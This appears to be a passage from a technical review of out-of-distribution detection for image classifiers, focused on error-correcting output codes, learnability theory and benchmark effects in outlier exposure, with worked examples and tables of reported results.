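The scales σₖᵢ are also learned. The score for each position is its distance to the nearest prototype, and the OOD score for the scan is the sum of these scores. A map of the distances shows a doctor which regions look unusual.

To train the score, Cho and colleagues convert each distance into a "probability of inclusion", the chance that a random member of the class would lie even further from the prototype. With two features this is exp(−D/2), so a distance of 1 gives 0.61 and a distance of 10 gives 0.007. If a is the average probability of inclusion over a training scan, measured from the correct prototypes, and b is the average over an outlier, measured from the nearest ones, the loss is

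L_out = −log a − log(1 − b)

The main network trains on both this loss and its usual one. Cho and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods without reduced segmentation accuracy. Transformed scans seem a sensible substitute for faults in preparing or acquiring images, which are among the problems the method targets. It is less clear whether they prepare a network for an unfamiliar disease.

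### Can any detector work against every source?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that sees only in-distribution examples. If a share a of later inputs are OOD, its risk is

(1 − a) × (share of in-distribution inputs flagged) + a × (share of OOD inputs accepted)

The learner is given the set of possible pairs of in-distribution and OOD sources, but not the actual pair. The question is whether enough examples can bring the risk close to the lowest possible value for every pair.

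If the two sources overlap, even a perfect learner makes mistakes. Earlier theoretical work had also found a limited impossibility result for sources that do not overlap, and Garov and Chaudhuri extended it to every kind of detector. For example, suppose the training examples are a thousand numbers between 0 and 1. Every number in that range might be in-distribution, or only a trillion scattered numbers might be, with OOD inputs filling most of the space between them. The thousand examples would look the same either way. A detector that accepts the gaps misses the OOD inputs in the second case, while one that rejects them wrongly flags almost everything in the first. Collecting more examples does not help, because there could always be even more scattered numbers.

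Further assumptions can rule out such cases. The table distinguishes between guarantees that need a different number of examples for each pair of sources and guarantees with one number that is enough for all pairs:

| Assumption | Enough examples for each pair? | One number for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| The sources do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region has a bounded size |
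| No overlap, and the density of one source changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the in-distribution region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the in-distribution source has a density | Yes | No |

If the gap between in-distribution and OOD inputs is wider than τ, a detector can accept only inputs that lie within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an OOD input, and it flags fewer in-distribution inputs as the training examples cover more of their region. However, the number of examples needed to cover a region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may produce features with such a gap. The guarantee then depends on the network keeping the features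 of OOD inputs away from those of in-distribution inputs, and no theorem here proves that it will.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem that no single number of examples is enough for all pairs under two conditions. The first is that there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that the possible sources could divide into in-distribution and OOD in every way. The second is that the sources may spread their probability freely within their regions.

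If the training outliers came from the actual OOD source, detection would be ordinary binary classification. When outliers come from another source, the developer still has to assume that the two sources are alike in the ways that matter for detection.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate the gains?

For near OOD inputs, the gain from outlier exposure probably depends on which outliers are used. Both CIFAR datasets were drawn from Tiny Images, so the outliers and the near test set come from the same collection even after the CIFAR images are removed to prevent exact repeats. With Tiny Images as outliers, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-100 images by 0.070, while with OpenImages the gain over the matching baseline was 0.004. For CIFAR-100 classifiers tested on CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.042 with Tiny Images and practically zero with OpenImages.

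Training with Tiny Images as outliers also raised the AUROC of CIFAR-10 classifiers from 0.832 to 0.909 on OpenImages photographs, which come from a separate collection, so shared origin does not fully explain the improvement.

The gains on far OOD inputs look more genuine because some of the test images have little in common with the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with web photographs as outliers, improved from 0.799 to 0.998 on one kind of random noise, and their house-number classifier improved from 0.964 to 0.998 on icons.

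Even so, some near-perfect scores may reflect how the images were processed. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that when the training data and outliers were resized differently, the network learned to recognise the resizing and failed on new datasets. They consider OpenImages free of such clues, but their results make this uncertain. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and OpenImages as the outliers, the binary output accepted none of the classroom scenes and 0.9% of the faces, all of which had to be shrunk to CIFAR's size. It accepted 54% of Tiny Images, which are already that size. The same kind of network trained with Tiny Images as the outliers accepted only 4.6% of them.

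## How does an error-correcting output code work, and why might it expose an unfamiliar input?

An error-correcting output code (ECOC) needs no training outliers because it changes the labels rather than the data. It replaces each class label with a string of bits, called a codeword, which the model learns to predict. The codewords are longer than they need to be to tell the classes apart. A detector can then reject an input whose predicted bits are too far from every codeword.

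### One binary task per column

Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, studied the scheme as a way to make fewer mistakes on known classes. They write the codewords as the rows of a code matrix. Their recipe for small numbers of classes gives this matrix for four:

| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
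|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each column defines a binary task. Bit 1 separates cats from everything else, bit 2 separates cats and ships from dogs and trucks, and bit 5 separates animals from vehicles. Seven separate classifiers can learn these tasks, or one network with seven outputs can learn them all. To classify a new image, the system collects the seven predicted bits and picks the class whose codeword differs from them in the fewest positions (the smallest Hamming distance).

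A truck should produce 0011001. If the classifier for bit 2 makes a mistake, the result is 0111001. This is one bit from the truck's codeword, three from the cat's and the ship's, and five from the dog's, so the answer is still "truck". If bit 1 is wrong as well, the result is 1111001, which is two bits from both the truck's codeword and the cat's, so it no longer identifies a single class.

Let d be the smallest distance between any two codewords. After e errors, the string is e bits from the right codeword and at least d − e bits from every other. The right codeword therefore stays the nearest as long as e is less than d/2, and the number of errors that the code can always correct is

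t = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, d is 4 and t is 1.

Ordinary classifiers use one-hot labels, such as 1000 for cat and 0100 for dog. Any two of these differ in two positions, so t is zero. A single error can turn 1000 into 1100, which is equally close to cat and dog.

Dietterich and Bakiri compare classification to sending a message, the class, through a noisy channel made up of the input features, the training examples and the learning algorithm. With decision trees, the codes significantly improved accuracy on six of eight datasets and made no significant difference on the other two. In pronouncing the letters in English words, accuracy was 74.3% with a code, 70.0% with an ordinary decision tree and 68.6% with one tree per class. With neural networks, the codes significantly improved accuracy on three of five datasets.

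### Choosing the matrix

For M classes and N bits, a result called Plotkin's bound limits the distance:

d ≤ ⌊(N/2) × M/(M − 1)⌋

With ten classes and 16 bits, d can be at most 8, and a Hadamard code achieves this. Such a code can be built by repeated doubling, starting from the single row 0. Each doubling lists every row followed by itself, then every row followed by its complement. This gives 00 and 01, then 0000, 0101, 0011 and 0110. Any two rows differ in exactly half their positions, so two more doublings give 16 codewords of 16 bits at distance 8. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, use Hadamard codes with deep networks. For CIFAR-10 they take the first ten rows of a 16-row matrix.

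The columns should differ too. If two columns are the same, a deterministic learning algorithm produces the same classifier twice, and every mistake counts as two errors. Complementary columns have the same problem, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves the task unchanged. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore want each column to be far from all the other columns and their complements. With K classes there are 2^(K − 1) − 1 useful columns, which is 7 for four classes and 511 for ten.

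A Hadamard code does not automatically meet this requirement. If the 16-row matrix is built by doubling, its first column is 0 for every class and so defines no task. In its first ten rows, eight pairs of columns also differ for only two of the ten classes. Verma and Swami leave choosing rows with better columns to future work. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) searches for a matrix with more varied columns. But Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, point out that in practice this method trains a single network in which only the top layer differs from bit to bit.

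Sharing layers makes it more likely that several bits will be wrong at once. Verma and Swami therefore train four separate networks, each predicting a quarter of the bits. Ahmed, Zor and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Ensembles Using ECOC*, compare one classifier per bit with a single network that has an output for every bit. The single network is faster roughly in proportion to the number of bits, but they think it can only approximate the accuracy of the separate classifiers. Even the separate classifiers all use features extracted by the same trained network.

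It can also matter which class gets which codeword. The assignment made little difference on Dietterich and Bakiri's pronunciation task, where accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 73.8% across five random assignments of a 61-bit code. But Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, found a wider range when they tested all 3.6 million ways of assigning ten codewords to ten classes. With a random 8-bit code and simple linear classifiers, accuracy on handwritten digits ranged from about 77% to 88.5%. They could test every assignment because ten classes can be split into two groups in only about 500 ways, so they could train one classifier for each split and reuse it.

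The best assignments gave similar codewords to similar classes, because fewer of the binary tasks had to separate classes that look alike. On CIFAR-10, these assignments averaged about 32.5% accuracy, compared with 29% for typical ones and 25.5% for those that gave similar classes dissimilar codewords. Five random assignments would easily miss these extremes, and a 61-bit code can also correct more errors than an 8-bit one. With a Hadamard code, the assignment made much less difference, because every pair of codewords is equally far apart. Evron and colleagues suggest that giving similar classes dissimilar codewords might still be better against deliberate attacks, where the main danger is confusing two such classes.

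### Why most strings match no class

Some codeword is always the nearest, so decoding alone never rejects anything. Fentham and colleagues accept the nearest codeword only if it is within a chosen radius of t bits, and otherwise refuse to classify the input. The matching OOD score is the distance to the nearest codeword:

S(x) = minₖ (Hamming distance from the predicted bits to codeword k)

Suppose that an unfamiliar input produced n random bits, like coin flips. The chance of accepting it would be the share of all strings that lie within t bits of one of the M codewords:

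M × (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, t)) / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. The formula holds if t is no more than ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋, which ensures that no string is within t bits of two codewords. With 16-bit codewords, 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697 strings are within 3 bits of each codeword. For ten codewords, that makes 6,970 of the 65,536 possible strings, or 10.6%.

A useful code must also accept familiar inputs. The last column below gives the share of familiar inputs that a code would reject or misclassify if each bit were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others:

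| Code for ten classes | Radius | Random strings accepted | Familiar inputs rejected or misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, distance 1 | 0 | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 bits, one-hot | 0 | 0.98% | 40.1% |
| 16 bits, distance 8 | 0 | 0.015% | 56.0% |
| 16 bits, distance 8 | 3 | 10.6% | 0.70% |
| 32 bits, distance 16 | 7 | 1.05% | 0.014% |
| 64 bits, distance 32 | 15 | 0.012% | below 0.001% |

One-hot labels already reject 99% of random strings if the ten outputs are independent yes-or-no answers rather than a softmax. However, they would also fail on 40% of familiar inputs. A longer code with error correction accepts fewer random strings and fails on fewer familiar inputs, if the bits behave as the calculation assumes.

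The distance could also help to tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. If an image is halfway between a cat and a truck, only four bits are in doubt, because the two codewords agree on bits 3, 4 and 7. The predicted string is then at most two bits from one of the two codewords, whereas the string 1000000 is at least four bits from every codeword.

Dietterich and Bakiri use a different measure of confidence, which would not capture this distinction. Their classifiers output a probability for each bit, and the distance to a codeword is the sum of the absolute differences. Confidence is the gap between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest codewords. If the four doubtful bits of the cat–truck image have a probability of 0.5, the gap is zero, as it is for an image whose seven bits all have a probability of 0.5. The distance to the nearest codeword, however, is 2 for the first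 image and 3.5 for the second.

### Why an unfamiliar input does not produce random bits

Suppose the four-class system receives a photograph of a horse, and each classifier produces the most sensible output. The four classifiers that each single out one class all output "not this class", and the classifier for bit 5 outputs "animal". These outputs fix five bits, giving 0??1111. Of the four possible strings, 0001111 is one bit from the dog's codeword and 0111111 is one bit from the cat's. If the two remaining bits are uniformly random, a detector with a radius of 1 accepts the horse half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a random seven-bit string.

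The classifiers may also depend on the same features. If 16 linear classifiers all use the same two features, their boundaries are 16 straight lines, which divide the plane into at most 137 regions, so at most 137 of the 65,536 possible strings can occur. The number of strings around each codeword is then a poor guide to where unfamiliar inputs will fall. If an airplane has the same features as a dog, every bit will match the dog's codeword, however long the codeword is. Separate networks for each bit could learn different features, but they train on the same images and may learn similar ones.

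Even partial agreement is enough to defeat the code. Suppose an unfamiliar image somewhat resembles one of the known classes, so that each bit independently matches that class's codeword with some probability. The chance that the detector accepts the image as that class is then:

| Probability that a bit matches | 16 bits, radius 3 | 32 bits, radius 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 1.06% | 0.105% |
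| 75% | 40.5% | 43.2% |
| 80% | 59.8% | 69.8% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 98.8% |

When the bits are random, doubling the code's length cuts the acceptance rate tenfold. Doubling no longer helps at 75% agreement and makes detection worse at 80%, because both codes allow errors in just under a quarter of their bits. Real networks seem much closer to the lower rows than to the first. In one test by Fentham and colleagues, a 16-bit code for handwritten digits accepted 66% of clothing images.

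Dietterich and Bakiri recognised that the method depends on errors in different bits being independent. Because they trained every classifier with the same algorithm on the same data, they expected highly correlated errors, which a code can't correct. The errors were nevertheless fairly independent, and they called explaining why the key open problem. One possible reason is that each classifier learns a different task, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble all learn the same one.

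Even if the classifiers make independent errors on familiar inputs, the code may fail to detect an unfamiliar one. For example, they could make unrelated mistakes on photographs of dogs and still all treat a wolf as a dog.

### What theory says about noisy classifiers

*The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of how a code's design affects errors on known classes. It measures excess error, which is how much more often the code is wrong than an ideal classifier that always picks the most probable class. In the paper's model, each binary classifier's estimate is the true log-odds of its bit, ln(p/(1 − p)), plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The noise is independent from bit to bit. The decoder multiplies the probabilities that the classifiers give to the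 bits of each codeword, then picks the class with the largest product.

Their results are sharpest for codes that include every way of separating n classes from the rest. For these codes,

excess error ≤ (M − 1) × exp(−κd), where κ = ln²((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)) / (2σ²)

and λ is the smallest allowed gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. The bound falls exponentially with the distance d. Length by itself is not enough: for any code, if the codewords of the two most likely classes stay within a fixed distance of each other, some excess error remains however many bits the code has.

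For codes of this type with n of at least 2, Kumoi and colleagues also found the exact rate at which the error falls as the number of classes and the distance grow, known as the reliability function:

E = ln²(θ₁(1 − θ₂) / ((1 − θ₁)θ₂)) / (8σ²)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. If they are 0.5 and 0.25 and σ is 1, E is about 0.151, so each extra bit of distance eventually cuts the error by about 14%. Doubling σ divides the rate by four. These are simulated results for those values, using codes that separate every pair of classes from the rest:

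| Classes | Binary classifiers | Distance | Most probable class not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 45 | 16 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 190 | 36 | 0.06% |

The theory also explains why very short codes fail. With 256 classes from ImageNet, numbering the classes in binary takes only 8 bits, but the smallest distance between codewords is 1 and the error rate was 87%. The code that separates every pair of classes had an error rate of 12.8% but required 32,640 classifiers. A Hadamard code for M classes uses far fewer bits, reaching a distance of M/2 with only M − 1, but its exact rate is unknown.

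Kumoi and colleagues then drop the assumption of independence and replace d with an "effective distance". Noise that shifts every classifier's log-odds equally does no harm if all the codewords have the same number of 1s, because it cancels when the decoder compares classes. Noise attached to a class is much more damaging. Suppose that some random amount raises the log-odds of every bit that is 1 in the dog's codeword, and that each of the other classes has its own such amount. If these amounts have variance σ_c² and each bit also has independent noise of variance σ₀², the effective distance is

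d / (σ₀² + σ_c² × d/2)

for codes whose codewords are all equally far apart and have the same number of 1s. With σ₀² = 0.6 and σ_c² = 0.2, a distance of 10 gives an effective distance of 6.3, and a distance of 100 gives only 9.4. The limit is 10, however long the code.

Real classifiers showed signs of this limit. On subsets of 8 to 12 classes from CIFAR-100, codes that separate every three classes from the rest had 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance of codes that separate every pair, yet their error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher. Kumoi and colleagues estimated the noise in these classifiers and found that class-level noise explained most of the correlations in it. The two codes had nearly the same effective distance, although the model mispredicted the size of the difference in error.

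These theorems do not cover unfamiliar inputs. The model assumes that the true probabilities of the known classes add up to 1 for every input, which makes no sense for a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The decoder also never rejects an input. A larger distance between codewords makes a dog more likely to be recognised as a dog, but the theory doesn't predict what string a wolf will produce. The measured class-level noise may still make detection harder, because a similar shift on an unfamiliar image would push many bits towards the same codeword.

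## What have experiments shown about output codes on unfamiliar inputs?

Verma and Swami ran the main early experiments with deep networks. Their paper is mostly about images altered on purpose, but they also tested random noise.

### Decoding by correlation

Verma and Swami write the bits as 1 and −1. The network produces one logit per bit, and the function tanh squeezes each logit into the range from −1 to 1. If o is the resulting list of outputs and Cₖ is the codeword of class k, the probability of class k is

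pₖ = max(o·Cₖ, 0) / Σ max(o·Cᵢ, 0)

The correlation o·Cₖ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the outputs o and the codeword Cₖ. It is high when the outputs agree with the codeword, and negative correlations count as zero.

Here is an example with a four-bit Hadamard code and the outputs (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.2):

| Class | Codeword | Correlation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 0.50 |
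| Dog | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Truck | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Ship | (1, −1, −1, 1) | −0.8 | 0 |

Any two codewords of a Hadamard code have zero correlation, so a network that outputs the exact codeword for "cat" gives "cat" a probability of 1. This would not be true of every code.

The same decoding works with one-hot labels if the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, replaces tanh. Verma and Swami argue that this alone makes a classifier less overconfident. With two classes and logits of 10 and 5, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.993. The logistic function turns both logits into numbers close to 1, so the new decoding gives the first class about 0.50. The softmax gives the two classes similar probabilities only when their logits are nearly equal, while the new decoding also does so whenever both logits are large.

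### The noise test

The noise images had random pixels, each drawn independently and uniformly from the full range. Verma and Swami measured the share of these images for which the highest class probability was below 0.9. Higher is better:

| Labels and decoding | Separate networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax | 1 | 0.270 | 0.404 |
| One-hot, correlation | 1 | 0.684 | 0.492 |
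| 16-bit code, correlation | 1 | 0.673 | 0.700 |
| One-hot, correlation | 2 | 0.905 | 0.495 |
| 16-bit code, correlation | 4 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| 32-bit code, correlation | 4 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| 64-bit code, correlation | 4 | – | 1.000 |
| One-hot, softmax, adversarially trained | 1 | 0.351 | 0.981 |

The 16-bit code with four networks did far better than the plain softmax classifier on both datasets. It was also slightly more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs (88.8% against 86.4%).

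The cause of the improvement is less clear. On MNIST, the new decoding raised the score from 0.270 to 0.684 with the same labels. Adding the 16-bit code in a single network gave no further improvement, but splitting the one-hot outputs between two networks helped a lot. On CIFAR-10, the decoding helped only a little, and splitting the one-hot outputs hardly helped at all. The code helped by itself, and it helped much more with four networks. But comparing that version with the two-network one-hot version changes both the labels and the number of networks.

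The table does not include an ensemble of four ordinary softmax classifiers, which would have been a useful comparison. Its last row shows that a code is not always necessary. The network in that row has ordinary labels and an ordinary softmax, but its training included deliberately altered images. It nearly matched the coded networks on CIFAR-10, though it had about 20 times as many parameters as the 16-bit ensemble, and it did poorly on MNIST.

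The cutoff of 0.9 also means something different for each decoder. Suppose 15 bits of a 16-bit Hadamard code match a codeword perfectly and the last output is zero. If five of the other nine classes have the opposite value for that bit, the highest probability is 15/(15 + 5) = 0.75. This is below the cutoff, so a single undecided bit is enough to pass the noise test. A fair comparison would set each cutoff so that every classifier accepts the same share of familiar images, as FPR95 does.

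On MNIST this probably matters little, since all the models gave high probabilities to nearly all ordinary digits. For CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami plot the probabilities but do not report what share of ordinary photographs fell below 0.9, and they acknowledge that they had not carefully studied calibration. Uniform noise is also far OOD, so even a perfect score on it is little evidence that a model can detect new kinds of animal or vehicle.

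### What the probability leaves out

Suppose the outputs in the four-bit example are (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), one tenth of the cat's codeword, so all four bits are close to undecided. The correlation is 0.4 with the cat's codeword and zero with the others, so "cat" still gets a probability of 0.4/0.4 = 1. Dividing by the sum of the correlations discards the size of the outputs, just as the softmax discards a constant added to every logit.

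An obvious alternative is to skip the division and use

S(x) = −maxₖ (o·Cₖ) / N

where N is the number of bits. The exact codeword then scores −1 and the weak copy scores −0.1, so the weak copy looks much less familiar. If every output is exactly 1 or −1, the correlation equals N minus twice the Hamming distance, so this score ranks inputs by their distance to the nearest codeword. For outputs in between, it gives the same ranking as the distance that Dietterich and Bakiri used.

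Verma and Swami did not test whether it would detect more unfamiliar images. It should help if those images produce weak outputs, which would fit Pearce and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar images often activate a network's features weakly. But tanh flattens large logits, turning 3 into 0.995 and 6 into 0.99999. If an unfamiliar image pushes every logit above 3 in magnitude, the size of the outputs carries almost no information.

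The closest evidence comes from ordinary classifiers, where the largest logit keeps information about size that the largest softmax probability loses. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), switching from the probability to the logit raised the average AUROC of two CIFAR-100 classifiers from 0.794 to 0.803 and from 0.773 to 0.781. In *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023), the same switch raised the average AUROC of CIFAR-10 classifiers on four far OOD datasets from 0.907 to 0.911, but worsened FPR95 from 32% to 42%. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports that scores sensitive to the size of a network's features consistently showed promise in large-scale tests. Dropping the division in correlation decoding is therefore worth trying, but these results suggest a small gain at best on CIFAR, and perhaps a loss at some thresholds.

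### Older rules for refusing to answer

Researchers added a reject option to output codes well before anyone used the codes with deep networks. In *A Framework for Multiclass Reject in ECOC Classification Systems*, Marrocco, Simeone and Tortorella (2007) compared two rules. The "external" rule rejects an input if its bits are too far from the nearest codeword. The "internal" rule erases any bit whose classifier output, on a scale from 0 to 1, is too close to 0.5.

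Erasing a doubtful bit can be better than guessing it. With ν wrong bits and μ erased ones, a code with distance d still identifies the right class if

2ν + μ < d

An error uses up twice as much of a code's correction capacity as an erasure. A code with distance 8 can handle three errors, seven erasures, or two errors and three erasures together. Erasing bits helps when more than half of the erased bits would have been wrong.

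To decode, the system fills the gaps with 0s and finds the nearest codeword, then does the same with 1s. It keeps whichever codeword agrees better with the bits that were not missing, and rejects the input if both codewords agree equally well.

Marrocco and colleagues tested the two rules on four small datasets of glass, satellite images, yeast and spoken vowels, with 6 to 11 classes and codewords of 14 to 31 bits. They gave practically the same trade-offs between errors and rejections. Applying the internal rule first and the external rule second was better almost everywhere. Simeone, Marrocco and Tortorella (2012), in *Design of reject rules for ECOC classification systems*, developed the same two approaches further.

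The 2007 tests used only known classes. On unfamiliar inputs, the external rule could catch confident bits that together match no class, while the internal rule could catch uncertain bits. These include the outputs at one tenth of a codeword's values, which would round to a perfect match.

However, the combined rule has a weakness that matters more for unfamiliar inputs. In the seven-bit code for cats, dogs, trucks and ships, the first bit separates cats from the rest. An unfamiliar image might give a confident 1 for that bit and undecided outputs for the other six. Filling the gaps with 1s gives 1111111, which is the codeword for cats. Filling them with 0s leads to a codeword that differs on the one decided bit. The system therefore classifies the image as a cat with a distance of zero. Because this distance can rest on a single bit, a detector for unfamiliar inputs should also count the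 undecided bits, or erasures.

A later system, described in *Exploiting Coding Theory for Classification* (Marrocco and Tortorella, 2016), uses codewords that satisfy a set of parity checks, each of which requires certain bits to add up to an even number. A failed check reveals an error, and the checks also help repair wrong bits and fill in erased ones. The system was meant to improve accuracy on known classes, and it did so on benchmark datasets. But an output that is a valid codeword passes every check, even if it results from errors or an unfamiliar image.

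ECOC-OS, which Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) present in *The design of error-correcting output codes algorithm for the open-set recognition*, learns new classes from the inputs it rejects. It uses a rejection rule to find inputs from unknown classes, groups them into clusters, and treats each cluster as a new class. It then adds a row to the code matrix for each new class, along with classifiers that separate it from the known ones.

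ECOC-OS does not require retraining the existing classifiers. In this kind of code, a bit classifier may ignore some classes during training, and the matrix marks those entries with a zero. ECOC-OS replaces some of the zeros according to how the existing classifiers tend to respond. It relies on the fact that unfamiliar inputs do not produce random bits, which usually makes detection harder. If photographs of wolves consistently produce similar bits, those bits can help define a codeword for wolves.

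ECOC-OS performed better than other open-set methods on 16 datasets. This comparison supports the procedure as a whole, but the second step needs a collection of rejected inputs. A developer who only wants to detect the first input from an unfamiliar class still depends on the rejection rule.

### Exact matches with a short code

In *Deep Neural Networks Classification via Binary Error-Detecting Output Codes*, Klimo, Lukáč and Tarábek (2021) use a code to detect errors but not to correct them. Each codeword has four bits that identify the class and six check bits calculated from them, as in the cyclic redundancy checks that catch errors in data transmission. Of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, 16 are valid codewords, and ten of those represent the CIFAR-10 classes. The system rounds each output to 0 or 1 and rejects the image unless the resulting string is one of those ten.

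One network learns all ten bits together. Its confidence in a class is the lowest agreement between any output and the matching bit of that class's codeword. If a codeword starts 1, 1, 0 and the outputs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the agreements are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the confidence is at most 0.7. Training raises this minimum for the correct class.

If unfamiliar images produced random bits, the system would reject 99% of them. These are the actual shares rejected by three networks, with the figures for CIFAR-10 calculated from the reported accuracies and error rates:

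| Network | CIFAR-10 (familiar) | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 1.2% | 10.3% | 11.6% | 11.2% | 20.6% |
| Large convolutional | 1.1% | 12.4% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 46.1% |
| ResNet | 0.8% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 11.6% |

The networks rejected unfamiliar images more often than familiar ones, but they still accepted about nine in ten digits. For most unfamiliar images, the output exactly matched one of the ten class codewords, even though those codewords make up less than 1% of the possible strings.

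The training method may be partly responsible. Klimo and colleagues train the bits as a group so that the network can use the dependence between them, as the softmax does. This gave accuracy close to that of an ordinary classifier, but a network trained to produce whole codewords may tend to produce them even for a handwritten digit.

The paper lists a rejection rate of zero for the softmax on every dataset, because a softmax without a threshold never rejects anything. The output code's advantage largely disappeared once both methods had thresholds. With thresholds that kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 high, the two convolutional networks detected CIFAR-100 and clothing images about equally well with either method. The softmax did better with stricter thresholds. The code did better on noise, especially with the ResNet, but the softmax did better in the other ResNet tests.

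### How many errors should a detector correct?

Fentham and colleagues use longer codes and train a completely separate network for each bit. They use Reed–Muller codes, which build each codeword from a polynomial whose variables and coefficients are all 0 or 1. A polynomial in m variables has 2ᵐ possible inputs, so its codeword has 2ᵐ bits. Each bit is 0 if the polynomial's value at that input is even and 1 if it is odd. If no term multiplies more than r variables together, any two codewords differ in at least 2^(m − r) positions. With m = 4, setting r to 1 gives 32 codewords that differ in at least 8 positions, and setting r to 2 gives 2,048 codewords that differ in at least 4.

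A developer can change the acceptance radius, which is the number of errors that the system corrects, after training. Fentham and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and tested them on uniform noise and clothing images. The "random strings" column gives the share that would be accepted if every bit were a coin flip:

| Code | Errors corrected | Digits rejected | Random strings accepted | Noise accepted | Clothing accepted |
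|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, distance 8 | 0 | 3.9% | 0.015% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| 16 bits, distance 8 | 1 | 2.1% | 0.26% | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| 16 bits, distance 8 | 3 | 0.5% | 10.6% | 48.9% | 66.0% |
| 32 bits, distance 16 | 0 | 14.7% | below 0.001% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 32 bits, distance 16 | 1 | 3.4% | below 0.001% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| 32 bits, distance 16 | 2 | 2.2% | below 0.001% | 0.03% | 8.0% |
| 32 bits, distance 16 | 7 | 0.2% | 1.05% | 23.3% | 60.7% |

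Even pure noise did not produce random bits. When it corrected no errors, the 16-bit code accepted noise about 40 times as often as the coin-flip calculation predicts, and when it corrected three, nearly five times as often. Images of clothing were even harder to reject, probably because they share edges and shapes with digits.

With little or no error correction, the codes detected clothing images well. The 32-bit code with one error corrected accepted 96.6% of digits and only 3.6% of clothing images. But correcting more errors quickly made detection worse. For the 16-bit code, going from zero to three corrections raised the share of digits classified correctly from 96.1% to 99.1%, but it also raised the share of clothing images accepted from 6% to 66%. The more of a code's redundancy is used to correct errors, the less is left to detect unfamiliar inputs.

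A longer code did help when both codes rejected about 2% of digits. The 32-bit code accepted half as many clothing images as the 16-bit code, but it needed twice as many networks.

In a second run, Fentham and colleagues supplied the comparison that Verma and Swami's noise test lacks. They trained an ensemble of 16 ordinary classifiers, which rejects an image unless a large enough share of them agree on its class. They also included confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains a single network to give equal probabilities to heavily altered images. The rows below pair settings that reject similar shares of digits:

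| Method | Digits rejected | Noise accepted | Clothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit code, no errors corrected | 3.2% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Ensemble, unanimous | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16-bit code, two errors corrected | 0.8% | 8.2% | 25.5% |
| Ensemble, 80% agreement | 0.8% | 9.3% | 0.01% |
| CCAT, confidence above 0.9 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The code and the ensemble detected noise about equally well, but the ensemble was far better at detecting clothing, although both used 16 networks. This is the strongest evidence against output codes as detectors of natural images. The ensemble's networks were much more likely to disagree about images of clothing even though they all learned the same task, whereas the supposed advantage of output codes is that each network learns a different one.

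Fentham and colleagues suggest a reason. A classifier that must tell all ten digits apart may need high-level features, while a network that only decides whether a digit belongs to one group of classes may need only simpler ones, which a shirt is more likely to share with digits. They did not test this explanation directly. Results also varied between runs. With three errors corrected, the 16-bit code accepted 66% of clothing images in the first run and 52% in the second, but this variation is much too small to explain the ensemble's advantage.

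CCAT did even better than the code with a single network, but its altered images serve as training outliers, which the other two methods do not use.

### Words as targets

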